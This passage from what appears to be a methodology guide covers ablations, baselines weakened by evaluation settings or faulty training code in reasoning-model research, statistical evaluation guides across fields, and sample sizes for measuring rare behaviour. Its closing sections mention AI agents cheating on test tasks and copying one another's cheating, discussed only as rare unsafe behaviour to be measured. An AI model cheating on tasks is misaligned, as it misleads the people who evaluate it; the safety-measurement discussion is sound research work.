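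An *ablation* removes one part of a method to find out whether that part causes the improvement. A high score alone doesn't show this. In AlgoPerf, an entry using AdEMAMix, which adds a long memory of earlier updates to AdamW, came second of 13 under the single-configuration rules. But its settings phased in the memory over 500,000 steps, and training on the nine tasks was planned to last only 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory had almost no effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as a well-tuned AdamW, and its second place is no evidence that the memory helps. Another entry that did use the memory came twelfth, but the two entries also differed in other settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the memory's effect.

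In an ablation, the version without the new part needs its own tuning, because removing a part can change the best values of the other settings. In Xin's comparison, which is an ablation, most of the apparent benefit of fading the weight decay disappeared once each version was tuned separately.

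## Baselines weakened by evaluation settings or faulty code

A well-chosen, well-tuned baseline can still score too low if the researcher tests it under poor settings or trains it with faulty code. Several such cases came to light in 2025 and 2026 in research on teaching language models to reason. The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model attempts many maths problems, a program rewards correct final answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. Papers report how much the score rose, so the baseline is the model before this training.

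### How much the settings can change a score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine published models with 20 seeds each. The seed affected only how a model sampled its answers, and no model was retrained. Two of the benchmarks, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

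They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because with 30 independent questions the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their later results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 7 points on AIME'24 and below 2 on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. A single run on AIME'24 is therefore still nearly useless for detecting a gain of a few points.

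Averaging over seeds removes this noise but not the effect of the settings. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved some models' average scores by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures generally gave better scores. A tight limit on response length stopped models before they reached an answer. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also did worse without their usual prompt format.

Running the same model on five computer clusters gave AIME'24 scores that differed by up to 8 points. Part of this difference was probably chance. If the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points and each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 4 points even if the clusters were identical. Even so, a researcher who copies the baseline's score from another paper and runs only the new model risks mistaking a difference in equipment for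 an improvement.

### Which gains survived a common evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues then evaluated many published models on the same hardware and software, with suitable settings for each. They used ten seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the larger ones. Nine of the models were made by further training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its much larger R1.

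They found no significant improvement in six of the nine models. Two of these had been trained mainly to give shorter answers, but three were OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Two others, FastCuRL and II-Thought, improved on some benchmarks but, in the authors' judgement, not significantly on the newer AIME'25. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, from 28.7 to 37.0 per cent on AIME'24 and from 22.3 to 30.3 per cent on AIME'25.

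The split between models that improved and models that did not is less clear than this suggests. Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations gives p = 0.03 for FastCuRL's gain on AIME'25 and p = 0.02 for the AIME'24 gain of STILL-3, one of the six models said to have shown no improvement. Neither p-value accounts for the number of comparisons or for variation between training runs.

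Gains were much clearer for models that had not already learned to reason from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-weight maths model, scored 64.3 per cent on MATH-500. Three versions trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5 and 79.4, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9. The main exception to this pattern was Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 83.9 against 77.1 for the instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

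### Low baselines in widely read papers

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the reported score of the untrained model was well below its official score or the one in *A Sober Look*. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the properly evaluated baseline.

Two of the seven papers made especially surprising claims. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from rewards unrelated to whether an answer was correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that training on a single problem worked about as well as training on more than a thousand. The table gives their MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math models, with the baselines Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

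| Model size and training | Reported baseline | Re-evaluated baseline | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, reward for answer format only | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| 7 billion, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
| 7 billion, rewards for correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| 7 billion, one training example | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 |
| 1.5 billion, one training example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |

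With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding format disappears. But this estimate isn't fair either, because the last two columns come from different evaluation setups, and better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without retesting the trained models. Their essay therefore shows that the papers' evidence was too weak to establish the size of the gains, but it does not show that the gains were false. They ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual outputs so that others can settle such questions.

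### How a baseline loses points

A scoring program has to extract the final answer from a model's text, and it often reads only the box in which the model is supposed to put that answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured the effect by scoring the same outputs twice. In one example, the untrained model wrote that the correct answer was B, while the trained model put B in a box. A program that read only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 questions from a science test, the measured accuracy gain from training was 30.6 points with this program and 9.8 points with one that also read answers in the text.

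Lyu repeated this for four pairs of models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, using several public scoring programs. On average, 82 per cent of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. When other language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77 per cent. These are not corrections to published scores, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests that they do not normally score. The effect was almost absent in a larger pair of models, whose untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that the choice of rule for extracting answers can change how models rank.

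Missed answers explain less of the dispute over MATH-500. Lyu found that on maths problems both trained and untrained models put nearly all their readable answers in boxes. Wang and colleagues' untrained 1.5-billion-weight model used a box in only 60 per cent of its responses, but the scoring program was not missing correct answers outside the boxes. A language model that checked the whole response for the correct answer gave an accuracy of 35.8 per cent, against 36.0 from the scoring program. A more likely cause is that up to about 40 per cent of responses ended in repetition, and some of these may never have reached an answer. Wang and colleagues ran this benchmark at temperature 0, which can encourage repetition.

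The prompt matters at least as much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues to their Spurious Rewards work, reports that asking the 7-billion-weight model to solve problems using Python raised its score by 15.0 points. Replacing the usual instructions with meaningless placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points, to about 68.8, only 2 points below the score after training with random rewards.

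### The authors' replies

Shao and colleagues answer that their findings hold with several different prompts. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. It proposes that *clipping*, the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update, can strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is writing code to work through problems.

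Wang and colleagues tested the format objection. Rewarding the smaller model only for giving a readable answer raised its score from 36.0 to 65.0, compared with 73.6 when the reward depended on correctness. They also put the single training example, with a solution, into the prompt of each untrained model. This raised the larger model's score from 51.0 to 75.4, close to the 79.2 it reached after training. The smaller model's score rose only to 59.0, compared with 72.8 after training. They conclude that better formatting accounts for much of the gain but not all of it. Their results support this, although only about 4 of the larger model's 28-point gain required training.

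### When the surprising claims hold

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested these claims on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using both maths problems and logic puzzles. They argue that the surprising methods work only when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

Random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 40.8 to 57.5 but lowered Llama's from 32.5 to 26.8. On SynLogic, a set of puzzles that Qwen could hardly solve, training on the full data raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 42.6, while training on one example did not help. Rewards for correct answers worked best for both models.

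Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of the text, while Llama could complete only 3.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped both models on puzzles about invented arithmetic operations, which neither model could complete from memory. The review treats the question as open.

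The study by Wu and colleagues also has a baseline problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, whereas Wu and colleagues report 40.8 before training and 57.5 after training with random rewards. Their measure of ability also can't fully distinguish weak formatting from the "alignment" between model and task that they propose. A model that can solve a problem but often fails to present its answer properly will have a low average score and a high pass@k, a pattern that alignment could also produce. On the invented-operations puzzles, Llama improved from 60.4 to 69.2 with random rewards and to 68.8 with rewards for format alone. Qwen gained much more from random rewards than from format rewards, so formatting doesn't fully explain its gain.

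### Two software faults in the standard pipeline

The standard way to train a reasoning model has two stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning then improves it further. Many papers proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine the two in one stage, and reported that these beat the standard pipeline. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that faulty software had weakened the baseline in several of these comparisons.

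The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a program often splits a batch of examples into small parts, calculates the required change to the weights for each part, and adds the results. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory, it used only the result for the first part. If a batch had eight parts, each update ignored seven-eighths of the examples. The fault dated from September 2024 and produced no error message.

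The smaller fault was in how OpenRLHF, another library, averaged the training loss. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The average over all tokens is 1.9, but the software would have averaged the two averages and got 1.5, giving the short part half the weight instead of a tenth.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each fault repaired separately, using three seeds per version. The scores cover only the fine-tuning stage and are averaged over six benchmarks.

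| Version of the software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 |
| Loss calculation repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimiser repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| A separate library, verl | 53.8 |

The close agreement with verl is good evidence that the repairs were correct. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser fault lowered only the baseline's scores.

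With both stages trained correctly, the standard pipeline averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with the best published mixed-policy score of 53.2. With a tenth of the reinforcement-learning steps, the pipeline scored 55.6. On three tests outside mathematics, however, the mixed-policy method SRFT scored higher than the pipeline, with 62.5 against 59.9.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected pipeline scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. That 22-point gap is less certain because the 21.5 comes from a paper that used a simpler prompt. But Limozin and colleagues ran two mixed-policy methods themselves, and these scored only 14.4 and 15.6.

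Faulty code does not explain every weak baseline in this group. SRFT fine-tuned its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used, and some of its other settings differed too. Limozin and colleagues scored 48.3 when they reproduced this baseline, against 53.8 with the usual settings, so this was a tuning problem of the kind described in the previous section. For two other methods, they could not confirm which software settings the baseline had used. They add that mixed-policy training might still help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which none of the papers had tried.

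### Why more seeds do not help

Let Δ be the true difference between the new method and a sound baseline, and let b be the number of points the baseline loses through poor settings or faulty code. If the new method is unaffected, the experiment estimates

Δ + b

instead of Δ. More runs reduce the random error around this sum but leave b unchanged.

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as correct fine-tuning, and a researcher compares it with the faulty version. Then Δ is 0 and b is 5.7 points. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, three runs of each method would typically give a 95 per cent interval from 3.9 to 7.5 points and a p-value of about 0.001. With 100 runs of each, the interval would narrow to between 5.5 and 5.9 points, and the researcher would be more confident of an improvement that does not exist.

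### Checks that would have caught these errors

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable prompt, temperature or length limit | Reproduce the official or an independent baseline score before training; count responses that stop early or repeat themselves |
| Scoring program misses correct answers | Score the saved outputs with a second program, and read a sample of those marked wrong |
| Training mainly improves the format | Give the untrained model a worked example; train another copy with rewards for format alone |
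| Different hardware or evaluation software | Run both models on the same system |
| Faulty training code | Train the baseline in an independent library and compare the loss, size of updates and final score |
| Poor training settings | Try the settings that competing papers used for the same baseline |
| Result specific to one model or a memorised test | Repeat the experiment with another model family and a benchmark newer than the model |

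Reproducing a baseline's official score is the best first step because it takes little computation and no training. The evaluation settings have to match those behind the official score. Alibaba's official scores for Qwen2.5 base models, for example, used prompts with worked examples, while Hochlehnert and colleagues used prompts without them. If a researcher cannot reproduce the official score, the paper should report both scores and explain the difference.

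This check would not have exposed the DeepSpeed fault, which affected training and not the evaluation of the original model. One visible sign of the fault was that the faulty runs recorded much smaller updates than correct ones. Another was that earlier papers reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the full prompt, and so used a simpler one. After correct fine-tuning, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty, which suggests that the earlier failure came from poor training and not from a limitation of the model.

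## Which fields have evaluation guides and which lack them

Several fields have published guides to comparing randomised algorithms, but many authors do not follow them. The guides give different advice, partly because a run takes a second in one field and a day in another.

### What the guides recommend

Software engineers use randomised algorithms for tasks such as generating tests and fixing bugs. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) recommend thousands of runs wherever possible, since many of these programs finish quickly. They also recommend the Mann–Whitney test, the Vargha–Delaney effect size, and random search as a minimum baseline. If each run either succeeds or fails, they suggest Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, and the odds ratio, which divides one method's odds of success by the other's.

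*Fuzzing* means looking for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. They recommend running repeated trials of 24 hours each (they ran 30 themselves), using a significance test, and counting the bugs found rather than relying only on *coverage*, the amount of the program's code that the inputs reach.

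*SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of fuzzing research, describes a later guide by Böhme and colleagues. The guide recommends running each fuzzer on at least ten programs, at least ten times per program, for at least 12 hours per run, and preferably doubling each number. Comparing two fuzzers this way takes at least 2,400 hours of computing, or 19,200 if every number is doubled.

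The table adds guides for other fields and two general ones from 2026.

| Field and guide | Repetitions | Test | Effect size | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (Arcuri and Briand) | Thousands where possible | Mann–Whitney; Fisher's exact test for success or failure | Vargha–Delaney; odds ratio | At least random search |
| Fuzzing (Klees and colleagues; Böhme and colleagues) | At least 10, preferably 20 or more | Mann–Whitney or bootstrap | Required, for example Vargha–Delaney | The fuzzer that the new one builds on |
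| Evolutionary computation (Carrasco and colleagues) | Several runs on each test function | Rank tests if scores are not normal; Bayesian tests | Difference, with intervals at every confidence level | Leading entries in the field's 2017 competition |
| Reinforcement learning (Colas, Agarwal, Patterson and their colleagues) | From a power calculation | Welch's t-test | Interquartile mean; probability of improvement | A few well-chosen competitors |
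| Language processing (Ulmer and colleagues) | Depends on the observed variance | A suitable significance test or a Bayesian analysis | Absolute or relative gain | Full details of each model's tuning |
| Drug discovery (Ash and colleagues) | 25, from repeated cross-validation | Analysis of variance, then Tukey's test | Difference in means, with its practical meaning | Simple methods and the state of the art |
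| General (Krishnamachari) | At least 10; 30 is comfortable | Rank tests by default | Difference in natural units, with a 95% interval | Strongest reasonable alternative |
| General (Williams) | No fixed number | Bayesian tests with a region of practical equivalence | Cohen's d | One reference method, compared with each of the others |

Under the language-processing guide, researchers check whether they have enough runs by adding a constant to one set of scores, as if the method had improved. They then resample the scores many times and count how often the test detects the improvement. If it rarely does, they need more runs. The drug-discovery guide uses analysis of variance to test whether any of several methods differ, then Tukey's test to compare every pair while limiting the chance of even one false positive.

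The drug-discovery guide is also unusually specific about practical importance. In one example, Ash and colleagues compare models that predict whether a compound dissolves well enough to be a useful oral drug. One model found 17 more of every 100 soluble compounds than another, which is far more useful for a chemist to know than a difference in average error.

Security researchers have a recent guide too. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful comparisons of methods for detecting network intrusions. Random forests did best in the first, with 99.9 per cent accuracy against 98 per cent for two kinds of neural network. Simple deep networks did best in the second, and recurrent networks in the third. Le thinks the results most likely differ because of how the evaluations were designed, since the studies differed in choices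 that can change accuracy by more than the gaps between methods.

### Where the guides conflict

The recommended number of runs varies from ten to thousands, largely because of the computation each run requires. But ten runs are enough only for large differences. In the simulations described earlier, the Mann–Whitney test with ten runs per method missed a difference of one standard deviation about half the time. With 5,000 runs per method, a t-test would usually detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so a significant result means little without an effect size.

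Results from ten trials can also change after more trials. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), the fuzzers AFL and Fairfuzz clearly beat a third, AFLFast, after ten trials, but after 30 trials all three did equally well. The paper advises researchers with little computing time to add trials before making each trial longer. This advice conflicts with the 24-hour rule, and short trials favour a fuzzer that finds easy bugs quickly over one that eventually finds more bugs.

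The guides differ most directly on rank tests. Arcuri and Briand prefer them because the results of software testing are often far from normal. If each random input has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a bug, random testing needs 100 inputs on average, but half of the runs need 69 or fewer, and the most likely number is one. Krishnamachari also recommends rank tests by default. Ash and colleagues prefer tests of means, which tolerate moderate departures from normality and give an effect size in the original units.

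As with training runs, whether to use a rank test or compare means depends on the claim. Suppose a new technique always needs 85 inputs to expose the bug. Random testing needs fewer in 57 per cent of runs, so a rank test favours it. But a team looking for hundreds of such bugs would need fewer inputs in total with the new technique, because its mean is lower. With thousands of runs, comparing means works despite the skewed distribution.

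Rank tests have a clearer advantage when some runs reach a time limit before they succeed. The researcher cannot calculate a mean because the true times of these runs are unknown, but can still rank them as the slowest. Arcuri and Briand instead suggest comparing success rates first and, if these are similar, comparing the times of the successful runs. Without the first step, a method that either succeeds at once or fails completely would look fast.

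Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with fewer than about eight runs, which conflicts with the advice of Ulmer and colleagues described earlier.

### Do authors follow the guides?

| Papers | Number audited | Reported a significance test | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, 2009 (Arcuri and Briand) | 16 | 31% | Half had results from a single run; none gave a standardised effect size |
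| NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 2017 (Király and colleagues) | 121 | 3% | 32% gave confidence intervals, but none explained how they calculated them |
| Fuzzing, 2018–2023 (Schloegel and colleagues) | 150 | 37% | 55% used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment; 88% gave no effect size; 73% gave no measure of uncertainty |
| Biomedical machine learning, 2020–2025 (Zeng and colleagues) | 1,875 | 46%, including confidence intervals | Of 210 tests described well enough to judge, 97% wrongly assumed independent folds |

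The audits used different criteria, and the first is small, so the 95 per cent interval for its 31 per cent figure is wide, running from 14 to 56 per cent. *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, a later journal article, extended that review to papers from 2010 and reached the same conclusion. Most of the fuzzing papers appeared after Klees and colleagues published their guide. Without a comparable earlier figure, nobody can tell how much the guide helped, but most authors still omitted the test it recommends.

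In 15 per cent of the fuzzing papers, the authors followed the advice to use a significance test but ran too few trials to benefit from it. They used a Mann–Whitney test with five or fewer trials, and with three trials that test can never give a significant result. In 23 per cent, the authors did not compare their fuzzer with a relevant competitor, or even with the fuzzer on which they had built it. In eight papers, computing resources were divided unequally. In one, the new fuzzer had twice as many processor cores as its rivals, and in four it had preparation time that did not count towards the limit.

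Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. One paper introduced MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. Its authors had lowered one program's memory limit without saying so in the paper, and MemLock found the reported crashes in that program only with the lower limit. They had also counted "unique crashes", although one bug can cause many of these. On three programs, MemLock produced far more unique crashes than the older fuzzer AFL but found three bugs, while AFL found four.

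A missing baseline can hide how little a search contributes. Arcuri and Briand discuss an award-winning 2009 paper in which a program evolved fixes for software bugs. The paper reports 100 runs on each bug, which was exemplary, but no comparison with random search. Each run began with 40 random candidates, and for half of the bugs the program found a fix after an average of at most 41 candidates. Random search would probably have done about as well on those bugs.

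Pecher and colleagues found 415 papers that deal with randomness in learning from few labelled examples, where results are especially sensitive to chance. Of these, 254 only recognise the problem, typically by reporting an average over several runs, and 161 investigate it or try to reduce it. The survey left out papers that ignore randomness, so these figures do not measure compliance in the whole field.

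Stricter publication rules might help. Williams points out that some journals in medicine and psychology require authors to follow reporting guidelines. The NeurIPS checklist has an item on statistical significance, but that item mainly covers error bars for each method, which do not show the precision gained from a paired comparison. Krishnamachari has also released instructions that let an AI coding assistant check a draft paper against the guide.

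### Experiments that fit the guides badly

The first table omits several kinds of experiment that are now common in AI research, though specialised guides to some of them may exist. Many of the tools described so far still apply, but some of their assumptions fail.

Pretraining a large language model often costs too much to repeat. Ulmer and colleagues cite an estimate of $12 million for GPT-3, a model from 2020, and warn that without repeated runs it is hard to tell progress from luck. A partial solution is to use the variance of smaller models. In an experiment described earlier, five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082. If large models varied by the same amount, the losses from single runs of two methods would have to differ by about 0.032 to be significant. This assumes that variation stays the same as models grow, which nobody can check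 without repeating some large runs.

AI systems that search over programs or carry out machine-learning research may discard many attempts before they report one. If 1,000 attempts were equally good and their measured scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 3.2 points above the average by luck. The rules for hyperparameter search still work here. The researcher can count the whole search as one run, give a random search the same budget, and test the winner on data that neither search used. Corrections for multiple comparisons are less reliable because they assume the comparisons were fixed in advance, but the system chooses each attempt after seeing earlier results. With a complete log of attempts, readers can at least see how much selection took place.

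Agents that interact are not independent. If one agent cheats on a task, for example, others that see its work may copy it. The sample size for a claim about how cheating spreads through networks of agents is therefore the number of separate networks. Even if the correlation between agents in a network were only 0.05, 256 agents in that network would give about as much information as 19 independent agents. Krishnamachari recommends resampling whole groups when observations are correlated, which here means whole networks. But most tests for comparing two treatments also assume that treating one subject does not affect another, so researchers need to assign treatments to entire networks or model how agents influence each other.

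Some interpretability methods, which aim to explain what happens inside a model, train an extra network to break the model's activity into separate features. That network starts from random weights, so a new seed can produce different features. Repeating the method with several seeds is good practice, but each run produces a set of features rather than a score, so the researcher has to choose a way of matching features between runs before calculating their average agreement. Five runs give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs share runs, so the sample size is still five. Recalculating the average agreement with each run left out in turn is one way to estimate its uncertainty. High agreement shows only that the method is stable, since it could give the same wrong explanation every time.

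### Measuring rare unsafe behaviour

Safety researchers often want to compare models on rare behaviour. For example, one model might cheat in 0.8 per cent of its test runs and another in 4.1 per cent.

The earlier formula for the number of runs applies, with the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1−p), in place of σ²:

n = (z<sub>1−α/2</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1−p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1−p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub>−p<sub>2</sub>)²

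With rates of 0.008 and 0.041, a threshold of 0.05 and 80 per cent power, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0473/0.00109, or about 340 independent runs of each model. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few cheating runs, needs about 400. Distinguishing 0.041 from 0.080 takes about 580 runs by the formula, even though the gap is slightly larger, because the outcome varies more when cheating is more common.

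Suppose the test has 25 scenarios and the researcher runs each model 20 times on every one. That gives 500 runs per model, which is enough for a claim about these 25 scenarios.

A claim about other scenarios needs more evidence, because runs of one scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If there are m runs per scenario and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for correlated runs implies that N runs are worth only

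N / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 500 runs are worth about 260, and with ρ = 0.1 about 170, both fewer than the 340 needed. In the second case, even unlimited runs of the same 25 scenarios would be worth no more than 250, so only new scenarios would help. Testing both models on the same scenarios recovers some of this loss, since part of the variation between scenarios cancels out.

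A simple alternative is to average within each group of related results. Williams averaged 20,343 one-second observations of mice on video into 176 values, one for each mouse in each clip. In the example, the results would become 25 pairs of cheating rates. Rare behaviour is also a problem here because both models may have a rate of zero in most scenarios. If their rates differed in only five scenarios, a sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, however many runs there were. Publishing the rate for each scenario would let readers see whether a few scenarios account for most of the cheating.

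The number of runs needed grows quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500 independent runs of each model. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n. A model that never misbehaves in 500 runs could therefore still have a true rate of 0.6 per cent, which means misbehaving about 6,000 times in a million uses.
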